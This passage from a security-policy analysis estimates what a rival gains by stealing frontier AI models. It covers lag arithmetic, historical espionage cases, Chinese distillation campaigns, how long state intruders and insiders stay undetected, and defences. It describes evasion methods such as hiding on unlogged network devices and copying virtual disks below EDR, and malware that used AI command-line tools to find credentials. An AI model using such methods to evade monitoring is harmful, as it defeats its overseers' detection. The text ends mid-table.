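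The rival may instead stay at the old pace because it lacks the AI assistance or the chips to go faster. If the developer moves twice as fast, the rival's normal lag grows by half a month every month, from 7 months to 19 over two years. A frozen copy still ages by one month per month, but the rival's own models are also falling further behind, so they take ten months to overtake it instead of five.

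| Developer's pace relative to the rival's | One copy, never improved | Every new model copied |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12.5 | 84 |
| 1.4 times | 17.5 | 166 |
| 2 times | 25 | 228 |

One theft becomes twice as valuable at the higher speed, and continuing access becomes nearly three times as valuable. The rival can then stay within a few months of the developer only by copying.

The truth is probably between these cases. Chinese companies use AI in their own research, and the published gap hasn't obviously widened since late 2025. But that gap doesn't include internal models, so a rival could keep up with a developer's products while falling further behind the models the developer uses internally.

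The pace may not stay constant either. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a developer needs more and more help from AI to hold a doubled pace. By a rough calculation, Anthropic's researchers would already have to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. If better models keep increasing that help, a rival without them would fall behind faster and faster, and the figures in the last column would be too low.

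### What the calculation leaves out

Adding up lag-months treats every month of lag as equally important, but for some purposes a stolen model is useful only while the lag is very short. Suppose it is useful for breaking into foreign networks only while it is less than three months behind the developer, because after that the defenders have better tools. One frozen copy gives the rival one useful month. If the rival keeps learning, it gets about a month and a half. Copying every model gives eight useful months out of 24, so the advantage of continuing access is larger when measured in useful months than in total lag-months.

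A single figure for the lag also hides differences between skills. A rival may be level with the developer at mathematics but a year behind at running long software projects. The index averages across skills, while an intelligence service may care about only one.

The example assumes a single developer at the frontier, but in reality there are several. If the victim is 3 months behind the leading company, a newly installed copy leaves the rival 5 months behind the frontier, and one frozen copy is worth only 2 lag-months. A rival with access to several developers' networks could take whichever model was best at the time.

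The calculation also assumes that a theft doesn't change *k*. A stolen model that automates AI research could permanently raise *k*, in which case even one theft would lower the normal lag.

The 84 lag-months depend on two years of unbroken access and a successful copy every three months. Real intruders may keep their access for much less time or much more, and each transfer could expose them. An analyst who expects access to last only a year should count only the copies the rival could make in that year. Four frozen copies are worth 44 lag-months, including what the last one yields after access ends. The developer may also change its behaviour once it finds the intruder. If it halts research for a month to clean up its networks, the rival gains a month to catch up without stealing anything more.

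## What happened when rivals copied for years

The calculation puts a rival with continuing access only a few months behind the developer, because it assumes the rival can use each copy soon after taking it. East Germany, the Soviet bloc and China's AI companies have each copied more advanced competitors for years without catching up. Copying probably helped each of them, but how much it helped varied a great deal.

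### East German spying on West German industry

The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, logged the date, source and keywords of every technical report that its informants in the West sent home. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to test whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. They matched 151,627 reports to 16 industrial sectors, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

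Glitz and Meyersson measured total factor productivity, or how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, they took the reports each industry received over three years, scaled them by its output, and checked whether its productivity gap with West Germany narrowed over the next three. They allowed for the initial gap, patenting in both countries, lasting differences between industries, and changes that affected all industries at once.

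The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson ran two checks. One used only informants who were already in place in 1970. The other used the disappearance of productive informants, who they think mostly stopped reporting for unrelated reasons such as retirement. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. The second also gives some idea of what happens when access is lost, since industries whose good sources dropped out received fewer reports and did worse against the West.

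Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their working paper's simulation implied a reduction of only about 6%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In 1989 West German industry was still nearly three times as productive as East German industry.

Spying nevertheless cost very little compared with what it brought in. The American Economic Association put the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that its annual operating budget was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. He may have understated the budget, but the conclusion would hold unless he left out nearly all of the cost.

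Most of the benefit came from a small number of reports. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the reports they graded as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per report. Low-rated reports also seemed to help, but average ones did not.

East Germany also gained most where it was already close to the West. In the quartile of cases with the smallest initial gap, a given flow of information had about six times the effect it had in the third quartile. Where the gap was largest, Glitz and Meyersson found no clear effect. They suggest that engineers in the stronger industries were better able to apply stolen knowledge.

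In computers and electronics, a steady supply of stolen secrets slowed the growth of West Germany's lead over East Germany but didn't stop it. About two-thirds of the classified reports concerned this sector. By the working paper's figures, West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and it would have been 6.6 times without espionage.

The Stasi also responded to requests from industry. In November 1986 the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and by September 1988 Stasi sources had delivered manufacturing technology and a sample. But a sample did not give East Germany a modern chip industry. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, regards the chip project as the point where East German espionage reached its limits.

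The stolen information displaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, while patenting in West Germany did not change. In the working paper's simulation, this displacement cancelled roughly a quarter of the productivity that spying would otherwise have added. Meyersson told the journal *Science* that espionage was "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader", as reproduced by OODA Loop.

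Macrakis goes further and calls the programme a failure. Gudrais, in *The Seductions of Snooping*, quotes her view that science based on "pirated and cloned technology can never be a leader". She judges the programme by whether East Germany overtook the West, whereas the economists compare East Germany's performance with how it would have done without spies. Their comparison is closer to the question of how far access shortens a rival's lag.

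More recent cases suggest that the victim can lose more than the thief gains. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly known incidents against American firms, 80% of which benefited China. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, while firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully saw no such fall. Over ten years, American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60%, but Chinese exports in those sectors showed no net gain.

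These are very large effects to attribute to theft, and cases that reach court or the press may be unusually serious. If the estimates are even partly right, the lag calculation omits an important effect, because a developer that loses business to a copy may have less money for research and slow down. West German productivity showed no such slowdown, but West and East German firms barely competed for the same customers, whereas AI companies do compete, at least where their governments let them.

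### The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers

IBM began producing its System/360 computers, a family of machines that could all run the same programs, in 1964–65. The Soviet Union and its allies based their own family, Ryad, on it. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, but a senior Soviet official had leaked the plan at least five years earlier, according to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*. The abstract of *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's system.

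The Soviet bloc had excellent access to IBM's technology. Soviet organisations legally owned IBM machines and could take part in IBM's main user group, where customers exchanged programs. IBM supplied much of the software information. Time also reported that KGB agents had "evidently" taken a System/360 from West Germany in the late 1960s. But the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that technical information, both public and proprietary, helped the designers more than the machines did.

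The dates in the CIA's assessment allow a comparison of two generations.

| IBM family | IBM production begins | First prototypes of the copies | Copies in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1964–65 | 1971 | From 1972 |
| System/370 | 1970–71 | 1976 | Late 1970s |

The Soviet bloc took six or seven years to build a prototype copy of the IBM 360 and five or six to build one of the 370, but it was no quicker to deliver useful machines the second time. The Soviet versions of the 370 shipping in late 1979 still lacked virtual memory, the 370's most distinctive feature, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were main memory. By the time the first copies of the 360 went into production, IBM was already selling the 370.

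Manufacturing caused much of the delay. From 1971 to 1975, the Soviet bloc built only 10 to 15% of the Ryad computers it had planned, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). Soviet factories could not reliably make the same circuits as American ones, so designers changed the circuits and then had to change whatever depended on them.

The Soviet bloc also struggled with software, even though software is easy to copy. Western experts judged that it took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Young programmers found the work tedious and had little experience of integrating and testing large systems. The CIA doubted that they understood why IBM had organised its software as it did, and they made no significant improvements to it.

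Programs in standard languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL ran on different machines with little trouble. But IBM's microcode, the lowest level of instructions, was practically useless on Ryad computers because it relied on the speeds of IBM's own components. An attempt to use it anyway may explain the failures of the first Ryad machines.

Soviet engineers also copied design trends that American engineers had given up. The ES-1050, one of the larger Ryad computers, used 12-layer circuit boards, when American designers typically used no more than four layers for boards of that kind. Western articles had praised multilayer boards, and the CIA thought Soviet engineers might have missed that American firms later lost enthusiasm because the boards were hard to make. An intruder who could read a company's internal test results would be less likely to make that mistake.

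The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the lag to grow to around 15 years by the late 1980s, when the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. This was a forecast by a rival's intelligence service, but the agency was no more optimistic about the bloc's prospects in 1985, when it published *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up*. One reason the agency gave was that Soviet designers lacked good computers for designing new ones.

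Copying let the bloc avoid many of the risks of designing a new family of computers and in some cases saved labour and time. Even so, the lag grew over more than a decade of close attention to IBM's products. No one can observe what the bloc would have built on its own, so the growing lag doesn't show that copying was useless.

### Distillation of American AI models

Distillation is the closest current equivalent in AI, although it does not give the rival the model itself. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

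The six companies had taken billions of tokens of output, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They worked through networks of resellers and switched routes when an American company blocked one. Epoch AI's figure for distilling one leading Chinese model is about four billion tokens, which suggests that the companies took enough to matter. The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it made training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. The agencies also said that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

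Some details are doubtful. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been available since January of that year. The list might describe later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. DeepSeek had earlier denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples. A record of what a company collected also doesn't show how much its model improved as a result.

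The agencies' account suggests an explanation for the average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. An American company releases a model, and Chinese companies collect its outputs, train on them and release models of their own. By then American companies have a better model on sale, and the cycle repeats. The Chinese companies advance only when they have a new American model to learn from, so they neither catch up nor fall further behind. In the lag formula, an absorption delay of five and a half months and a new American model every three months would give an average lag of seven months.

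But those inputs were picked to produce that answer, and other explanations also fit. Under the catch-up equation, any rival that learns from a leader settles at a constant lag, whether it learns from published papers, new employees or distilled outputs, so a steady gap can't show which of these is responsible. The gap has not been especially steady either, ranging from four to 14 months.

Kimi-K3's results are also hard to explain by imitation alone, since the model beat Claude Fable 5 on about a third of the tests Moonshot published. Distilling several American models and combining their strengths might explain this, but so might Moonshot's own research.

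Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, disputed that distillation was the main cause of Chinese advances. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies used distillation, but that several other factors were "at least as important". Distillation mostly supplies training data, and to build a model a company also needs chips, a training method and people who can make it all work. She warned against assuming that Chinese advances rested only on theft.

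Six days earlier, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had given a House committee a more detailed list of causes, including designs that get more from scarce chips (Chan, 2026). Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek and Moonshot have devised versions of attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a text to the others, that use fewer computing resources. Several companies also store weights at very low precision to make their models cheaper to run. Chan also cited smuggled chips and the use of data centres abroad, and noted that American researchers recognise the published Chinese work as real innovation.

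Neither witness measured how much each cause contributed, and Toner said public information was not enough to determine the role of distillation. Both spoke in April 2026, before Kimi-K3 was released and the agencies published their findings, so they may have underestimated recent campaigns. But their main point still holds given the newer evidence. Distillation can save a capable company time and money, and it helps a company much less if it lacks the chips and engineers to train a good model.

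A long interruption in distillation would test the cycle explanation better than another count of tokens. If American companies blocked most distillation for a year and Chinese models fell further behind, that would strongly support the explanation. If the gap stayed near seven months, other causes would be enough to explain it.

### Why the results differed

Cold War copiers had to manufacture what they copied, and the Soviet computer programme lost much of its time doing so. A stolen AI model is already finished. A rival has to adapt it to its own chips, much as Soviet programmers had to rewrite IBM's microcode, but the weights themselves can move between machines much as a FORTRAN program could. Delays of five to seven years are therefore a poor guide to how long a rival would take to use stolen weights. They may be a better guide for stolen research secrets, which a rival has to turn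 into a working model with its own equipment and staff.

A rival also needs chips to run what it copies, and American companies are far ahead in spending. According to Chan, Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Skill made a difference even within the Soviet bloc. East German engineers built the ES-1040, which ran an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet-designed ES-1020. China's leading AI companies are much closer to the frontier than either country's computer industry was. They resemble the East German industries that gained most from espionage, so the growing Soviet lag is little reassurance for an American developer.

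Years of copying can also leave the copier dependent on its source. As IBM moved more of its operating software into proprietary microcode, the CIA expected the Soviet bloc to aim more of its spying at IBM to keep its own machines compatible. American AI companies can put similar pressure on rivals that distill their models by blocking accounts or, as the NSA, CISA and FBI advise, by subtly degrading the answers they give to suspected distillers. A rival that loses this access has more reason to break into the developer's network, where it could also take models before their release.

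The fall in East German patenting suggests that a rival which let its own research decline for several years might fall further behind than its normal lag once it lost access. The lag calculation leaves out this effect. Chinese AI companies show little sign of such a decline so far, so a developer that expels an intruder working for one of them shouldn't count on this benefit.

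## Estimating how long a state intruder stays undetected

The lag calculation assumed that a rival keeps its access for two years. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on how long the intruder can avoid detection. The best-known of the dwell times that security firms publish every year is about two weeks, which is far too low for a foreign intelligence service.

### Choosing a base rate

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the firm's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days across all intrusions and 122 days in cyber espionage cases. Those who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets its owner back into a network), went undetected for 393 days on average. In CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), American and Canadian agencies attribute its use to hackers working for the Chinese state.

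The overall median is low because many attackers are criminals who have no reason to stay hidden for long. Financially motivated groups made up 41% of the attackers Mandiant tracked in 2025, and espionage groups 16%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion 44% of the time, which a spy copying a model would not do. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a split between criminals who aim for immediate impact and spies who aim for "extreme persistence".

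A median also doesn't show how long the longest cases last. Suppose espionage accounts for about a sixth of intrusions and nearly all of those last more than 14 days. The overall median would then be 14 days whether the spies stayed four months or four years.

The trend is misleading for a similar reason. The overall median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Companies have probably become better at detection, but more ransomware would have lowered the median even if they were no better at catching spies. Mandiant thinks the recent rise likely reflects the number of cases involving espionage and North Koreans in remote IT jobs, not a general decline in detection.

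The espionage median of 122 days is therefore a better starting point. The BRICKSTORM average of 393 days isn't directly comparable, because a few very long stays can pull up an average. If an intruder had the same chance of discovery every day, that average would correspond to a median of about 272 days, still more than twice the espionage median. But the BRICKSTORM cases all involve a tool built for staying hidden, so they show how long a skilled group can stay undetected rather than how long a typical spy does.

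### Correcting for what the figures miss

Mandiant can only measure intrusions that someone has found, which makes its figures too low. Suppose a rival's hackers get into 100 companies, and 60 of those companies eventually notice, with a median dwell time of 122 days. Investigators would report 122 days, but only 30 of the 100 victims would have noticed by then. If each of the 60 has the same chance of discovering the intruder each day, it takes about 315 days for half of all the victims to notice. If fewer than half ever notice, investigators can't measure the median for all victims, however long they wait.

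Nobody knows what proportion of intrusions go undetected. The Stack reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, expected many organisations that searched for the BRICKSTORM group to find it had been in their networks for some time.

The companies that hire Mandiant also aren't typical victims, which could bias the figures in either direction. A company with poor security may never notice a spy and so never call an investigator, which leaves out some of the longest stays. Some of the shortest are missing too, because a company with good security may catch an intruder on the first day and handle it without outside help. The missing short stays are a reason to lower the estimate for a well-defended AI developer, though a leading developer probably attracts more capable intruders than the average espionage victim does.

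Short log retention makes dwell times look shorter than they are. Logs record who connected to which system and when, and companies commonly keep them for 90 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many BRICKSTORM cases, the logs from the time of entry had expired before the investigation began. An investigator who counts from the oldest surviving trace may miss months of earlier access.

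CISA could establish only a minimum duration for the intrusion at one victim. Chinese hackers used the organisation's web server on April 11, 2024, and still had access through BRICKSTORM on September 3, 2025, 510 days later. But they reached the server through a malicious program that was already on it, and investigators couldn't tell when that program had arrived.

An intruder can also keep access after being detected. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruder installed a new copy after the victim had begun investigating and set it to stay silent until a date months away. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a group known as VerdantBamboo, which had first broken into an organisation at least 18 months earlier, got back in after the initial clean-up. To estimate the full duration of access, an analyst should therefore add the time needed for eviction to the dwell time and allow for a failed eviction.

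### Why unmonitored network devices favour long stays

Most large companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops and servers. It records what programs do and alerts the security team to suspicious behaviour. Many network devices, such as routers, firewalls and the virtual private network (VPN) gateways that employees use to connect from home, can't run EDR because the manufacturer usually controls the system and limits what customers can install.

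Yoder and colleagues found that many companies have no complete list of these devices and don't send logs from them to the central system where analysts look for attacks. The devices have little storage, so they keep few records. A restart can also destroy the evidence of an intruder's program that exists only in memory.

An intruder can also use a network device to reach the rest of the network. Some passwords pass through the device, and an intruder with an administrator's password can log in to other systems without malicious software. To the security team, this looks like an administrator doing routine work. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders used legitimate accounts to log in to internal code stores and download whole repositories. They also read the email of developers and system administrators. At an AI developer, the same methods could yield training code and many algorithmic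 insights without access to any server that holds weights.

Virtualization servers have the same weakness. Each one runs many virtual computers, and the software that manages it sits below the level at which EDR works. An intruder who controls that software can copy a virtual computer's disk without starting the copy, so the security software on the disk never runs. BRICKSTORM's users consistently targeted these systems. They typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others in reserve.

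The intruders also made themselves hard to recognise. Yoder and colleagues never saw them use the same malware sample or control address against two victims, so a list of known threats was of little help. In some cases the intruders had deleted the malware from the live systems, and investigators found it only in old backups. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials and Blind Security* (2026) reports that another group with links to China took over routers, collected passwords from them and suppressed the logs that defenders would have used to find it.

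Defenders can still detect an intruder on a network device. These devices rarely need to contact the internet, except for updates and crash reports, or to log in to an employee's computer. A defender who records their traffic from outside the device can look for unexpected connections of either kind. Several of Mandiant's clients found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups.

### Long intrusions into technology firms

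The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that hackers who appeared to be working from China had access to the systems of Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone and network equipment, from 2000 or earlier. They used seven passwords stolen from senior executives, including the chief executive, and took technical papers, research reports, business plans and email. Nortel discovered them in 2004, after an employee noticed that an executive's account had downloaded an odd set of documents. The company changed the seven passwords, but the employee who led the investigation found signs months later that the hackers were still there, and believed they stayed until Nortel went bankrupt in 2009. The dwell time was about four years, but the hackers may have had access for nine.

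The best early evidence covering many victims is Mandiant's 2013 report on APT1, a group it identified as a unit of the Chinese army. APT1 had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006, many of them in information technology. It kept its access for an average of 356 days, and for four years and ten months in the longest case. It stole product designs, manufacturing processes, business plans and email, and took 6.5 terabytes from a single victim over ten months. Mandiant did not explain how each victim learned of the intrusion, but across all its 2012 investigations, nearly two-thirds of victims first heard from an outsider. By 2025 that share had fallen to 34%, and companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases.

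The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a Chinese group known as Chimera was in the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP from late 2017 until early 2020. The group took chip designs and the contents of mailboxes. It returned every few weeks to look for new material worth taking, which is very close to how a rival would use persistent access to an AI developer. NXP found the hackers only after they broke into the airline Transavia, where investigators noticed connections to NXP. NXP said that the theft had caused no material damage.

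The most recent of these cases is the breach of F5, an American company that makes network and security products. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025), which drew on people F5 had briefed, hackers broke in during late 2023 through F5's own software. F5's staff had left the software exposed to the internet, which the company advises its customers not to do. The hackers moved to F5's virtualization servers and then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people briefed said that intruders typically wait like this until the victim no longer has logs from the break-in.

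F5 learned of the breach on August 9, 2025, some 20 months after it began. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* reported that the hackers got into the development systems for BIG-IP, F5's main product line, and its engineers' knowledge-management platform. They took some source code, details of unfixed flaws, and configuration information for a small percentage of customers. According to Claims Journal, the intruders used BRICKSTORM malware and worked for the Chinese state, which a Chinese official denied. Neither account explains how F5 noticed the breach.

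Averaging these cases would not give a reliable base rate. The longest and most damaging intrusions are the most likely to become news, and the list leaves out every technology firm that caught an intruder within a week. Nortel and the early APT1 victims also lacked today's detection tools. But the cases do show that intruders have continued to go undetected for more than a year at technically capable companies, including one that sells security products. The SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns showed the same outside the technology industry.

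Nortel discovered its intrusion through an alert employee, and NXP through another victim's investigation. A developer can't plan on either, which is one reason to expect the time before detection to vary widely even among companies with similar defences.

### A range for a well-defended AI developer

For a state intruder with a foothold in an AI developer's network, a reasonable estimate of the median dwell time is six months, and anything from three months to a year is plausible. This assumes the developer is at roughly RAND's SL3, with a capable security team and EDR on its computers.

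The six-month estimate is a judgement. The espionage median of 122 days could easily rise to ten months when corrected for undetected cases and lost entry dates, as in the example of the 100 companies. But a developer with better defences than the average victim should detect intruders sooner, so the estimate is below ten months. The upper end of the range is longer than the 272 days estimated for BRICKSTORM because that figure also leaves out intruders nobody has found.

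The median alone gives little information about the chance of a very long stay. The table gives the probability that an intruder is still undetected after various periods. In the first three rows, the chance of discovery is assumed to be the same every month.

| Median dwell time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% | under 1% |
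| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Half of intruders at 3 months, half at 12 | 67% | 48% | 28% | 13% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Security teams soon find some intruders, who are careless or choose a well-monitored system. Those who survive the first few months tend to be better hidden, so their chance of discovery falls over time. The median in that row is just under six months, but the chance of lasting two years is about twice as high as in the second row. Two years of unbroken access is unlikely but far from impossible, and a developer that has seen nothing suspicious for six months has less reason to feel reassured than the second row implies.

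If most such intruders persist for years, as RAND states, the median would be well above this range. No published data can rule that out, but half of the victims in the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated noticed the intrusion within about four months.

The estimate should be longer if the developer can't say which of its network devices send logs to its security team, if it deletes logs after 90 days, or if the intruder belongs to one of the few states that can run OC5 operations. An intruder who only reads email and research documents leaves fewer traces than one who moves terabytes of weights, so the estimate for one asset may not hold for another.

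Better logging and monitoring could shorten the time an intruder stays undetected. Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year, in a central store that an intruder on the device can't erase. It also advises companies to search for intruders routinely, without waiting for an alarm. Monitoring software is becoming available for some devices that lacked it. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* describes how the company runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on its own BIG-IP devices at the edge of its network and offers the same protection to customers. A developer that does all of this could reasonably use three or four months as its median estimate for an undetected stay.

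AI could raise or lower the estimate, and the published dwell times are too old to show which. Mandiant's latest figures cover 2025, when attackers used AI mainly to research targets, deceive employees and write malware. Kutscher attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions that year to ordinary human and technical failings. Models have become much more capable since then.

Defenders can use AI to read far more logs than a human team could and to connect small oddities that occur months apart. Google Cloud advertises AI agents that monitor a network continuously and at "machine speed", but it is selling a product, and its example is the 22 seconds that one criminal group typically takes to hand access to another. Detecting a spy who does nothing for a year is a different problem. Still, AI developers can use their own best models for detection, including unreleased ones, which few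 other victims can do.

Intruders can use AI to find flaws in obscure devices, imitate an administrator's habits and rewrite malware for each victim. They can also use the victim's own AI tools. Mandiant investigated malware that searched infected computers for AI command-line tools and used them to look for credentials, including some for code repositories. Such tools are common at AI developers. The company's own agents may also be reading code and running experiments at all hours, and an intruder can hide among that unusual activity.

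For now, AI is a better reason to widen the range than to move its centre, because its effect will probably vary within a single network. AI should help the developer find intruders sooner on systems with good logs. But a detection model has no data from a router that sends no logs, and an intruder can still use AI to break into it.

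## Estimating how long an insider can keep supplying secrets

A developer that finds an intruder in its network can change every password, rebuild its servers and close the way in. None of this stops one of its own engineers from passing secrets to a rival, because the engineer gets a new password along with everyone else. The engineer may also hear about the clean-up from colleagues and warn the rival. An insider can usually keep supplying secrets until they leave, stop cooperating or come under suspicion.

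A rival can bribe or blackmail an employee or plant one, as North Korea does when it places IT workers in remote jobs under false names. Some employees may not know they are a source. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study worried most about human sources, including staff who give secrets away in conference talks or casual conversation.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case at an AI company is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI tasks in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential material to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. He copied the contents into new documents instead of moving the original files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

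The files described the equipment for training AI models, not the models themselves. They covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors' count of the files rose during the case. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, from March 2024, gives more than 500. By the end, the government had counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The government treated 105 of them as trade secrets.

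About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

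Google noticed Ding on December 2, 2023, or soon after, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. An investigator questioned him on December 8. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google did not yet know about them.

Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

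Ding collected material for a little under a year. Google's investigators found the old uploads 19 months after the first one, when they searched his history, so Google had the evidence all along. A full search on December 8 would have found it three weeks sooner, and a routine review of large uploads to personal accounts might have caught him in 2022.

On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for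 stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

Judge Chhabria saw no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In his ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

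The acquittal bears on whether the case is evidence of Chinese state espionage. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), an America First Policy Institute brief written four months before the acquittal, states that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. The judge's findings contradict that claim. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

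Ding looks like an opportunist with no handler (an intelligence officer who directs an agent). He was not very careful, since he promoted his company at a public event while still employed by Google. Yet he went undetected for 19 months, even though Google logged file transfers and ran software to catch data leaks. A trained agent who avoided publicity could probably have lasted longer. But Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the documents, so an agent seeking more closely held secrets might have had a harder time.

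### How long other insiders lasted

Court records from other companies give durations from a few weeks to several decades.

Saudi Arabia obtained information from two Twitter employees in succession, neither for more than about six months, but together for much of a year. According to the FBI's 2019 complaint, Ahmad Abouammo met a Saudi official in London in December 2014 and soon began looking up the account details of a government critic. He left the company in May 2015. That month a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, started accessing users' accounts, and by November he had gone through the data of more than 6,000 users. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him. The company confronted Alzabarah in early December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the *Joint Appendix* (2026) from his Supreme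 Court appeal reprints the lower courts' rulings.

A recent chip case lasted longer. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips. According to the indictment, an engineer who had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier, repeatedly asked former colleagues for details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process. The requests ran from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, when TSMC's monitoring detected unusual activity. The indictment shows no involvement by a foreign government.

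The longest case is Dongfan Chung, an engineer at the aerospace companies Rockwell and Boeing. The appeals court's 2011 ruling in *United States v. Chung* describes contacts with China that began in 1979, and he worked at Boeing until 2006. But most of the recovered correspondence dates from the 1980s, so nobody has shown that he supplied secrets steadily for 27 years. Investigators found him only because they were looking into another engineer.

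Chenguang Gong stole files in a single episode. He joined a research company near Los Angeles as a chip design manager in January 2023 and transferred more than 3,600 files, some of them on sensors for detecting missile launches. According to the US Department of Justice, the transfers took place over about four weeks, ending with his dismissal in April, and he accepted a job with a competitor partway through. He received a 46-month sentence. In August 2025, the AI company xAI sued an engineer, alleging that he had similarly copied confidential files shortly before he left to join OpenAI.

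| Case | Employer | Length of copying or supply | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
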